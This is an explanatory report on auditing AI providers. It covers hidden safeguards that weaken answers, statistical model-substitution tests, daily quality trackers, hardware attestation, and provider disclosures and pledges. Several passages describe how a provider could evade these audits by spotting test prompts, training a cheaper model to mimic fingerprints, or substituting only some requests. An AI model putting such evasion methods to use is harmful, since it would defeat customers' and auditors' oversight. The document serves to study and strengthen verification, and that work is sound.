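Suppose a hidden safeguard weakens 100 of the 1,000 answers in the invented example, so that the model gets 50 of them right instead of 70. The tester records 77%, the same as with a visible fallback, but cannot tell which answers were weakened. If the tester knew that *f* was 10%, they could conclude that full capability was no higher than 87%. Without *f*, full capability could be anywhere from 77% to 100%, even assuming that the safeguard never improves an answer. The tester would also have no reason to doubt that 77% was the model's real ability.

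The safeguard would have had a tiny effect on a general benchmark. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so it could change the score by at most 0.03 points on a test with the same mix of requests. But it could affect almost every request in a benchmark about building language models. The benchmark would then have measured the weakened model, and anyone using the result to judge how much AI could speed up its own development would have underestimated Fable.

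Vals AI's RSI Index gives models five tasks in language-model research and development. In September Fable 5.1 came first with 35.03%, ahead of Opus 5 with 32.10%. Anthropic now openly sends some requests on this subject to Opus 5, so Fable 5.1's score may partly reflect answers from Opus 5. Vals AI did not publish a fallback count for this test. It could get one from its logs, but under the safeguard of 9 June the logs would have contained nothing to count.

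Anthropic limited Fable 5.2's ability at kernel work during training, so a benchmark of that work measures the same limited ability that customers get.

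## Testing from outside which model answered

When a provider labels its fallbacks, a tester can count them in the logs. If the labels are missing or false, the tester can only examine the answers. A *model substitution test* is a statistical test of whether an endpoint, the address where a company offers a model, returns answers from the model the company claims to serve.

One answer is rarely enough to identify a model, because a model picks its tokens partly at random and its answer to the same prompt can vary. A tester can instead repeat the prompt and measure how often each answer appears. Suppose the real Model X, asked for a number from 1 to 10, picks 7 in 70% of its answers, and a cheaper model picks 7 in 40%. A single 7 is very weak evidence of which model answered. But in 50 answers the real model would pick 7 about 35 times and the cheaper one about 20 times, and chance rarely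 produces a gap that large.

A test can raise a false alarm when the provider has not substituted a model, or miss a substitution when it has. The test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real substitution. Neither the false-alarm rate nor the power means much alone, because a test that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero but no power.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested three obvious ways to identify a model from its answers, and none worked reliably. When asked what they were, models usually knew their family and developer, but they gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and a one-line system prompt got many of them to call themselves Llama. Software trained to recognise writing styles did no better than chance at telling 8-bit copies from the originals. Finally, the researchers turned off random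 sampling and checked whether hosts' answers matched those from their own copy of the model word for word. Across 100 prompts they found no exact matches, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared whole samples of answers from an endpoint with samples from a trusted copy of the model. They could run the copy themselves because they used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each of their 25 prompts asked the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article, and they collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source.

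The test counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If the endpoint runs the same model as the reference copy, an answer from each should agree about as often as two answers from the copy do. To see how large a gap in agreement chance can produce, a tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate. The test flags the endpoint if the real gap is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones. In trials with known changes, such as compressed or watermarked models, its median power was 77.4%.

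In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. All of the endpoints run by Microsoft, Deepinfra and Together passed. Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

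These failures show that the answers differed from the original model's, but not why. Perplexity's answers were less varied than they should have been, which a sampling setting could cause. Together passed even though it had disclosed that it used quantization.

In a later case, something as trivial as a missing space caused most of the alarms. When *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* applied the character test to a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, the test raised an alarm in every trial. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers put it back, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

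Their own method, the rank-based uniformity test, depends less on formatting. The tester takes 100 prompts from real chatbot conversations and sends each one to the endpoint once. A trusted copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times. The copy then scores every answer by how each token ranked among the tokens the model could have chosen at that point, so answers with more surprising words get higher scores.

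Next, the tester ranks the endpoint's answer by score among the copy's 100 answers. If it scores higher than 93 of them, it is at the 93rd percentile. If the endpoint runs the same model, every percentile is equally likely, so the 100 results should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they bunch at one end, something has changed. The test raises an alarm when a spread that uneven would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

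The power of this test against 4-bit copies of three small models was between 39% and 64%, averaged over every share of answers that could come from the copy, from none to all. Against 8-bit copies it was between 5% and 13%, which is close to useless. When the researchers tested Llama 3.2 3B on real hosts, the test raised an alarm in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, compared with 9% when they ran the same model themselves on a different chip.

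Both methods compare the endpoint with a copy running at settings the tester chose. An honest host may choose others. It may change the *temperature*, which controls how adventurous the model is in picking tokens, penalise repeated words, or add a default system prompt. *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026 by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this:

1. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
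2. A trusted copy of the model measures how surprising each answer is compared with what the copy would expect of its own answers, in standard deviations.
3. The tester adjusts the assumed temperature until these scores average about zero. An honest change of settings tends to shift the whole batch, so this step removes most of its effect.
4. The tester counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. A substitute model tends to produce a few of these, while the other answers look normal.
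5. The count triggers an alarm if it is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester runs the same procedure on honest answers under 16 to 19 different settings and uses the one that needs the most tolerance.

For short answers from the open model Qwen3.8-27B, more than 7 odd answers out of 200 would trigger an alarm. The researchers checked the method on 26 real endpoints that they had classed as honest, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When they replaced a tenth of the answers with real answers from substitute models, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

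The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When answers were short and a tenth of them were replaced, the test's power, or its chance of detecting the substitution, was 33%. In one version of the test with long answers, the power never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.

The same researchers gave the two older tests the same tolerance for honest settings. In the main comparison, where the answers were short and a tenth of them were replaced, neither older test detected anything.

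### Random choices as fingerprints

Language models are bad at producing random output, and their biases differ from model to model. Two of the 2026 methods use these biases to identify a model without access to its weights.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes IRIS, a test that prompts a model for random output, such as eight digits or 16 bits. Before the audit, the tester collects answers from an endpoint known to be honest and from models that a dishonest provider might substitute. A classifier learns to tell these answers apart using 179 features, such as how often each digit appears and which digits follow one another. The tester then sends the same request to the suspect endpoint many times. An answer that differs too much from the real model's counts as a *tell*, and the test raises an alarm if the endpoint produces more tells than an honest one would.

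The researchers tried this on 17 models available through OpenRouter, a large gateway, by mixing real answers from pairs of models. They used 80 requests per audit. On the 218 of 272 pairs that looked distinguishable in advance, the average false-alarm rate was about 2%, and the power depended heavily on how much had been replaced:

| Share of answers replaced | Power with 80 requests |
|---|---|
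| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

The method can also estimate the share of answers that were replaced, typically to within about four percentage points, if the tester has already collected answers from the substitute. It can detect a substitute the tester has never seen, with slightly less power. The 54 pairs left out of the table include close relatives, such as different sizes of Qwen3, which a host might plausibly substitute to save money. Some pairs had false-alarm rates well above the average. The highest was 56%, or 39% with a stricter version of the test.

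*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the other method, distributional fingerprint auditing (DFA). The method is for relays, which are companies that resell access to other developers' models. Its five questions, two in Chinese and three in English, ask the model to choose from a fixed set such as letters, numbers or colours. The tester first asks the developer's official API each question 1,000 times and stores the answer counts. To audit a relay, the tester asks it each question 50 times, making 250 requests in total.

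For each question, a chi-squared test calculates the probability that chance would make the two sets of counts so different. Suppose that, in the Model X example, the official API picked the number 7 in 700 of 1,000 answers and the relay picked it in 20 of 50. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 audits. DFA combines the five results with a formula that gives most weight to the strongest evidence, so it can detect a difference that shows up clearly in only one question. It raises an alarm when the combined probability is 5% or less.

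The researchers tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with each model posing as every other. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, DFA made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. Only one in 16 comparisons involved an honest relay, so a false-alarm rate of nearly 8% would still be consistent with that average. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and collecting the official answers cost at most 96 cents per model.

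These results are for relays that replace the model on every request. The researchers used stored answers to simulate relays that replace it on only some requests, so they haven't shown how well DFA works on a live service that mixes models.

DFA also often raised an alarm when the researchers kept the same model and changed only the instructions or sampling settings. DeepSeek's model failed at least 99% of audits after changes such as a request for lowercase answers. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, such as a new persona. Claude did better, passing at least 69% of audits after minor changes. A DFA alarm therefore means that the relay is doing something different from the official API, which a customer may want to know, but it doesn't prove that the relay is using a cheaper model.

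### How many requests are enough

IRIS comes with a formula for the size of an audit. Let *ε* be the share of requests that go to the substitute, and *q* the chance that one substituted answer gives itself away. Each request then has a chance *εq* of producing a tell. The chance that *m* requests produce none is (1 − *εq*)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−*εqm*). If the tester accepts a chance *δ* of missing the substitution, the number of requests needed is

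*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*).

If a provider substitutes 10% of requests and the tester has a 30% chance of recognizing each substituted answer, the tester needs about 100 requests (3.0 / 0.03) for a 95% chance of detecting at least one substitution. If the provider substitutes only 1% of requests, the tester needs about 1,000.

This assumes that a single tell raises an alarm, so honest answers must almost never look suspicious. If 1% of them did, an honest endpoint would have a 63% chance of producing at least one tell in 100 requests. That chance stays below 5% only if no more than about one honest answer in 2,000 looks suspicious. Confirming a rate that low would take about 6,000 answers from the trusted endpoint with no tells, by the calculation in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*.

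If honest answers look suspicious more often than that, the tester has to count the suspicious answers and decide whether there are too many. Suppose 5% of honest answers and 30% of substituted ones look suspicious. If an endpoint substitutes 10% of its answers, 7.5% of all its answers will look suspicious (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%). The tester needs about 1,000 requests to distinguish 7.5% from 5% with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the substitution.

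Testing is harder still because honest providers may change their settings, and the tester doesn't know which settings a provider uses. So the threshold has to be loose enough to pass the honest provider whose answers look most unusual.

| Honest answers that look suspicious | Requests needed to detect 10% substitution |
|---|---|
| None | About 100 |
| 5% | About 1,000 |
| 5% or 6%, depending on settings | About 3,000 |
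| 5% to 7.5%, depending on settings | No number is enough |

In the last row, a dishonest provider with ordinary settings produces exactly as many telltale signs as an honest provider with unusual settings, so sending more requests won't help tell them apart.

The experiments in *API-TAIL* show the same effect with real models. When the researchers set the temperature by a more conventional method, honest settings such as repetition penalties left more odd answers in the batch, and for long Qwen answers the threshold had to rise from 5 to 10. The test's power to detect that a tenth of the answers came from the previous release fell from 69% to about 6%. Leaving the penalties out of the honest settings didn't solve the problem, because the test then accused the model's own developer in 27% of audits with short answers.

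With the better method, doubling the audit to 400 requests raised the power from 69% to 93% for long answers and from 33% to 62% for short ones. Both results are still below the 95% assumed in the example, so it is best to treat 100 requests as a minimum for an easy case.

### Open and closed models

Which of these tests a customer can use depends mainly on who has a trustworthy version of the model.

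| Test | Requests per audit | Trusted reference it needs | Can it check a reseller of a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250 | About as many answers from a trusted source | In principle |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | The model's weights | No |
| API-TAIL | 200 | The model's weights | No |
| IRIS | 80 in the main trials | Answers from a trusted endpoint | Yes |
| DFA | 250 | 5,000 answers from the official API | Yes |

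Anyone with suitable hardware can run a reference copy of an open-weight model, and the host can't influence that copy. The tester still has to decide how much difference from it is acceptable. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared hosts that offered the same open model through OpenRouter and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. The paper attributes this to real differences in precision and low-level software. If nearly every host differs measurably from the others, a customer needs to know how large the difference is and whether it makes the answers worse.

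For a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6, the tester has to trust the developer's own API as the reference. That is reasonable for catching dishonest resellers, and some do appear to be dishonest. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites a 2026 survey of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models, in which Yage Zhang and colleagues found that about 45.8% of the endpoints failed a fingerprint check. Some of those failures may have innocent causes, since settings can easily trigger alarms. But a change of settings is unlikely to explain why one endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open model.

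The same approach can't show whether the developer is serving the right model. If OpenAI or Anthropic weakened a model for everyone, the official API and the resellers' versions would change together and still match. A customer can save answers from the official API and compare them with later ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest doing with their test. This can show that something changed between, say, March and April, but not whether the March version was the model in the announcement, or whether the change was an upgrade, a fault or a deliberate downgrade.

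Log probabilities give a tester more information than text does. Cai and colleagues considered them the strongest evidence available from software, although they also varied with the hardware and the program running the model. A tester of a closed model doesn't have the weights needed to calculate the expected values, and the provider can stop supplying log probabilities.

### Changes the tests miss

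Rare changes take many requests to detect. When Anthropic's misrouting fault began in August 2025, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Under the formula's ideal assumptions, with *q* at 30%, a tester would have needed about 1,250 requests to detect it. The real number was probably much higher, because the wrong servers may have given answers much like those from the right ones.

These tests can miss changes that only certain topics trigger. A request for colours or random digits wouldn't have set off the hidden safeguard that Anthropic applied to AI development in June 2026. Questions about pretraining might have, but a tester would have had no unweakened answers for comparison.

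The tests are also better at detecting a different model than a weakened version of the same one. IRIS raised an alarm in only 8% of audits after a small change in temperature, as intended, and in 61% when reasoning effort differed between minimal and high. Its designers don't treat a cut in effort as cheating, because a reseller that bills by the token earns nothing from it, but that argument doesn't apply to flat-rate subscriptions. DFA turns reasoning off wherever it can, as *API-TAIL* does in its short-answer tests, so in those tests a provider could halve a model's thinking time without affecting the result.

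How easily a test detects quantization depends on the model and the prompt. When the prompt requested 16 random bits, IRIS could recognise every answer from a 4-bit copy of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, so about 30 requests would reveal the copy if it answered 10% of them. IRIS recognised about a third of the answers from a smaller Qwen3 model, and none when the prompt requested a single number up to 100 from that model. *API-TAIL* almost never raised an alarm for hosts that openly ran 4-bit versions when the answers were short. With long answers from Google's Gemma model, the alarm rate for four such hosts ranged from 2% to 36%.

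A provider can also try to recognise the audit. Cai and colleagues describe a host that keeps a list of known test questions, answers those with the real model and uses a cheaper one for everything else. Requests for random digits are particularly easy to spot. In a test of IRIS, a simple text classifier recognised all 13 plainly worded requests and three of four disguised ones. Jiahao Zhang and colleagues showed in 2026 that a provider could also train the cheaper model to imitate the expensive one's fingerprint. Or it could use the cheaper model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the original model's answers with those of an 8-bit model, the character test did no better than chance.

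The main advantage of the rank-based test and *API-TAIL* is that they can use ordinary prompts, which are the best defence against a provider that looks for audits. Both need only one answer per prompt, so a company that sends thousands of requests a day to an open-weight host could in principle score the answers it has already paid for, leaving no special traffic for the host to recognise. The rank-based test's designers say they haven't tried it against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could use the real model for the prompts most likely to expose the cheap one.

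### Daily quality trackers

Another way to monitor a provider is to run the same benchmark every day and plot the score. This measures whether the model still does the work, which is what customers care about most. A substitution test may report a change because of a missing space, which seldom affects the score on a programming task.

Daily trackers are weak evidence because their samples are small. Suppose a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and the model solves 60% of them on average. If each result is independent, the daily score has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and on roughly one day in 20 it will be about 14 points or more away from 60. Even if the model never changes, around four months in five will contain at least one such day, so a worst-day score posted as evidence of a decline is probably noise.

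Averaging results over more days reduces the noise, but slowly. In this example, a week's average is usually within 5 points of the true rate, and a 30-day average within 2.5. A monthly average could therefore reveal a lasting fall of 5 points, but it would be much less useful for detecting a fault like the one that corrupted some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for three days in August 2025. Repeating the same tasks every day also reduces the noise if the model nearly always solves some of them and nearly always fails others, but it makes the tracker easier for the provider to recognise.

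No tracker of this size can reliably detect small losses. Cai and colleagues measured Llama 3 70B at 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit copy at 77.84%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 250,000 questions per version, if each version got a fresh random set. On GPQA Diamond, the 8-bit copy scored nearly 4 points higher than the original, so a tracker that relied on that test would have shown an improvement.

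A tracker also covers only the conditions it runs under. One that opens a new session for each task could not have caught the Claude Code bug that deleted reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour. If it calls the API directly, it will miss changes that a company makes only in its apps. To be useful, a tracker needs to publish the number of tasks, the effort setting and the margin of error with each score. A drop is worth taking seriously if it lasts weeks, or if a substitution test run at the same time also finds a change.

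### Certificates from the chip

All of these methods infer the model from its behaviour. With *hardware attestation*, a chip certifies what it ran. The provider loads the model into a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of the processor that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The chip calculates a short code, called a hash, from the software and the weights. Changing even one number changes the hash. The chip signs the hash with a key tied to the hardware, and the customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with a published one. A compressed copy of the model would have a different hash, however closely it imitated the original.

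NVIDIA has built this technology into its Hopper and Blackwell chips. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Llama 3 8B on one H100 chip with and without the protection. With 64 requests at once, closer to a commercial host's workload, the chip produced 943 tokens a second with it and 971 without, a loss of about 3%. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. They tested only a small model on a single chip, so the figures may not hold for a frontier model spread over many chips. Cryptographic proofs that don't rely on special hardware are much slower. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system by Kang and colleagues that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

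Attestation would defeat most of the tricks that fool statistical tests. If the chip certifies every answer, the provider gains nothing by recognising an audit, and a substitute model would be as easy to detect on one request in a thousand as on every request. But attestation works only if the provider agrees to offer it, which Cai and colleagues saw as the main obstacle. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the certificate has to cover everything that affects the answer. If a router outside the sealed area adds an instruction to the prompt, the certificate will correctly identify the model but won't show that the prompt was changed.

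For an open-weight model, customers can calculate the correct hash themselves from the public weights and inspect the software if it is open too. For a closed model, they can only check that the current hash matches the one the developer published. That check would reveal an unannounced change of weights under the same model name, which no outsider can reliably detect now, but not a hidden safeguard that was already in the certified software when the developer published the hash.

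## What providers disclose and promise

Statistical tests can catch a dishonest reseller, but they can't show whether a developer is serving its own closed model as advertised. Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore depend mainly on what those companies tell them. The companies disclose much more when one model replaces another than when the model a customer chose gets worse.

### Notices, labels and error codes

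According to Anthropic's help page, when one of its apps falls back to another model, the app shows a notice, labels the answer and changes the model picker. A user could overlook some of these signs, but probably not all three. None of them would appear if Anthropic lowered the default effort or changed the app's system prompt, as it did in Claude Code in early 2026.

OpenAI's Codex now shows a message before extra safety checks, and this message reaches users who would never have opened the logs of February 2026. Google's emails about its "latest" aliases give a company time to test the new model but don't help it explain an individual odd answer.

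API customers get more detail about refusals, if their software reads it. Anthropic sorts refusals into five categories: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. The category can also be null, so some customers learn that a classifier blocked their request but not why. When a fallback model answers, the usual field for the refusal reason is empty, but the marker showing where the fallback took over still gives the category. A tester who saves complete responses can therefore sort fallbacks by subject.

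Programs that display text as it arrives can easily record the wrong model. Anthropic sends the model's name at the start of the stream. If a classifier interrupts Fable partway through an answer, that name is out of date, and the program has to read the new one from the marker. Since later turns may have no marker, a log that relies on only the opening name or only the marker will miss some fallbacks.

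A model can also refuse without a classifier intervening. Anthropic's API returns such a refusal as ordinary text, so a program that counts refusals only by the stop reason "refusal" will miss it.

Blake (2026) warns in *Anthropic Opus 5.5 Cuts Price but Silently Reroutes Agents* that a business that records only the model it requested will miss every fallback. Contracts with clients often specify which model may handle which data, so a company could breach a contract when a classifier sends a request from Opus 5.5 to an older model. Blake acknowledges that Anthropic discloses the switch in the API response, although the headline calls the rerouting silent.

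OpenAI's API returns an error with the code "cyber_policy", which customers can easily tell apart from an answer. But they may not know what caused it, since the suspicious requests may have come from someone else in the organisation. Customers can appeal to OpenAI's support staff to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

### Snapshots and change logs

The same model snapshot, sold under the same name, can have different filters depending on where the customer buys access. Anthropic released its August 2026 update to Fable's biology classifier on its own apps and API first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow.

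The model behind a name can also depend on the customer. OpenAI tells companies approved for its cybersecurity programme that "alias resolution can change and depends on your approved access", so two companies could use the same alias on the same day and reach different models.

A change log lets customers compare the date of an update with the date their results changed, but it may not show how large the effect was. For example, Mercor had to retest Fable to show how far its score fell after the July classifier update.

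| Channel | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| App notice and label (Anthropic) | A switch to another model, and which model answered | Lower effort or a changed system prompt |
| Safety-check message (OpenAI's Codex) | That OpenAI considers a request risky | Changes unrelated to safety checks |
| Refusal category and fallback marker (Anthropic's API) | Who answered and, usually, why the first model declined | Refusals written by the model itself |
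| Error code (OpenAI's API) | That OpenAI blocked the request | Which earlier requests led to the block |
| Separate log event (Codex, Claude Code) | A switch, to anyone who checks the log | A weakened answer from the chosen model |
| Dated snapshot | Which version the customer asked for | New filters, or a redirected name like Google's in May 2025 |
| Change log or email (OpenAI, Google) | When an alias moved to a new model | Unannounced changes and accidents |

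The hidden safeguard that Anthropic applied to AI development in June 2026 would have escaped all of these channels, because Fable itself still answered.

### What the promises cover

When Anthropic replaced that safeguard with a visible fallback, it told customers, "You will see this every time it happens." This is a specific promise about one safeguard, and customers can hold the company to it. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic also wrote, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." That statement is much broader and would rule out any hidden safeguard if Anthropic treated it as a rule.

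Anthropic makes a narrower commitment in its developer documentation: "Fallbacks are visible either way," that is, whether the customer chooses the substitute model or lets Anthropic choose. The commitment doesn't cover safeguards that leave the same model in place.

Pearl reports that during the sabotage dispute in November, Anthropic's Edwin Arbus wrote, "We're not in the practice of intentionally disrupting users' work." This statement covers only the company's current, intentional conduct. Like his earlier denial about AI research, it was a reply to accusations on X and made no commitment about future models.

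OpenAI's promise about silent switching in Codex is limited too, since it covers only the control that offers a retry with a weaker model.

Some disclosures are useful without being promises. In its 22 September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said it had chosen a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to bypass the cybersecurity safeguards while it worked on reducing false alarms. Customers can infer that the filter blocks more harmless work than Anthropic would like. Blake recommends asking the company for fallback rates by subject before building important software on the model.

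### A specification for the whole system

Anthropic planned the June safeguard despite having published a specification for its model, *Claude's Constitution*. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that such a specification therefore guarantees little by itself, because a company can override it in the system around the model.

When a classifier detects a sensitive question, the same methods could make an honest model less honest, or make an impartial model favour a company or government. Forethought argues that such changes would be much easier to hide than a change in training. A company could introduce and withdraw them quickly, and apply them only to one political party or even one person. Governments could also pressure a company that had built these tools, as they have pressured social media companies to hide or promote certain speech.

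Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to degrade or alter answers through "undisclosed, conditionally applied inference-time interventions". These are hidden changes made while a trained model is producing an answer, and only for certain requests or customers. Companies would also have to prominently disclose any interventions they do use. Alternatively, they could apply their existing model specifications to the whole deployed system, or publish a separate "system spec" describing how that system behaves.

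The pledge would cover some of the practices that worry customers, but not all of them:

| Case | Would the pledge forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's hidden safeguard, June 2026 | Yes, but only because of the rule on prominence, since the system card disclosed it |
| An unannounced 3-bit copy on busy evenings (invented) | Yes, because it depends on server load |
| An unannounced trial of a new system prompt on 1% of users (invented) | Yes, if it alters their answers |
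| Claude Code's length limits, April 2026 | Probably not, because they did not depend on the user or subject |
| The limit on Fable 5.2's research skills | No, because Anthropic set it during training |

Providers often test small changes on a few customers before releasing them to everyone. A company could disclose in general terms that it runs such trials, but a disclosure broad enough to cover every trial could also cover deliberate weakening. A workable pledge against deliberate weakening would need a separate rule for trials, such as a limit on how long they last and a requirement to publish a record afterwards.

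A system spec could cover more, including default effort, system prompts and the subjects that trigger a fallback. Anthropic already publishes some of this, but not its default fallback routing for each model. It would have to update the spec often, and customers would need dated versions, because Fable's cybersecurity and biology classifiers both changed within two months of its release.

### Security and verification

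Anthropic hid the June safeguard because people can probe a visible one. But it had accepted that risk from the start for cybersecurity and biology, where it fears catastrophic misuse, by making those safeguards visible.

Providers can also make probing harder. Anthropic charges for some refusals for this reason, but the charge is small for short prompts. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 refused prompts would cost $40 at 400 tokens each and $10,000 at 100,000 tokens each. Limiting how many requests an account can send is probably a better defence against short probes.

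A notice that gives no reason would also tell an attacker less, and Anthropic's null refusal category shows that this is technically simple.

Verification is the more serious difficulty, because an outsider can't prove that a closed system contains no hidden rule. Forethought's first answer is whistleblowing, because employees who found their company breaking the pledge would have a clear reason to report it. Forethought acknowledges that this protection is "rather weak" and expects third parties to check compliance eventually. Whistleblowing works only if someone who knows about the intervention will speak, and a company could limit that knowledge to a few engineers.

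The pledge would at least be easier to check than Anthropic's denials. An auditor with access to a company's systems can look for a rule that weakens certain answers, but would find it harder to establish that nobody "intentionally" degraded a model. Maier (2026) argues in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that a seller can set a hosted model's quality through a control that buyers cannot see, without a fault or bad intentions, and a promise about intentions would not cover that.

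Maier applies the same concern to the launch page for Opus 5.5, where Anthropic compared the model with its own predecessor. Outsiders cannot check the conditions behind either set of results. Maier also notes that complaints about Opus 5 began within a week of its release and Opus 5.5 followed 60 days after that release. This timing isn't evidence that Anthropic weakened the older model, since complaints are also an ordinary reason to release a better one.

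An auditor would need to examine the company's code and settings, not just a sample of its traffic. If a hidden rule affected 0.03% of requests, as Anthropic estimated in June, an auditor would need about 10,000 randomly chosen requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. A sample of any practical size would almost certainly miss a rule aimed at one person. The auditor would also need evidence that the code under review was the code serving customers, which hardware attestation could help provide.

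### How to label a benchmark result

Customers who compare models need to know which configuration earned each score. Artificial Analysis' launch-day entry for Claude Fable 5 contains most of the necessary information:

| Item | Fable 5's entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | "Claude Fable 5", with no separate snapshot identifier | An alias may later point to another model |
| Date | 9 June 2026, with testing before release | Anthropic has since retuned the classifiers |
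| Effort | Adaptive reasoning at max effort | A customer on a lower setting may get worse results |
| Access tier | Public version with safeguards, through pre-release access | Vetted customers can get fewer restrictions |
| Flagged share | About 8% of tasks | Another model answered some of the test |
| Fallback model | Claude Opus 4.8 | A stronger or weaker substitute would change the score |
| Scoring rule | Fallback answers count towards Fable's score | Counting refusals as failures would lower it |

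Anthropic promises to keep the weights behind each model name fixed, so the missing snapshot identifier matters little here. Leaving it out would be a serious problem for an alias such as OpenAI's chat-latest, because the model behind an alias can change.

These details fit in one line, such as "Claude Fable 5, public safeguards on, pre-release access, max effort, 9 June 2026; 8% of tasks flagged; Opus 4.8 answers included; score 64.9."

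The label should also include the benchmark version. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives that model a score of 58 on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index. This score isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's 64.9 in June, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between. Despite the lower score, Anthropic's system card reports that Opus 5.5 matches or beats even the newer Fable 5.1 on many evaluations.

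The entry for Opus 5.5 lists its configuration as "Default Fallback", which is less informative than naming Opus 4.8. Anthropic chooses the default fallback model based on the subject of the request and can change its choice, so readers can't tell from the label which models contributed to the score.

On some tests, falling back to another model can lower a score more than refusing to answer would. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but doesn't penalise refusals. Fable fell back to Opus on 9% of the questions. If Opus got 40% of those right and 60% wrong, its answers would have lowered Fable's score by 1.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Counting the blocked questions as refusals would not have lowered the score.

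Testers can often supply the missing details from records they already have. UK AISI's Inspect, for example, records which model produced each response, although it does not apply the fallback setting to batched requests. Running the Intelligence Index on Opus 5.5 cost Artificial Analysis $8,708.20, which few customers would spend to check a score. A tester who saved each task's grade and answering model could publish the share of tasks that were flagged, and the score with refusals counted as failures, without rerunning the test.
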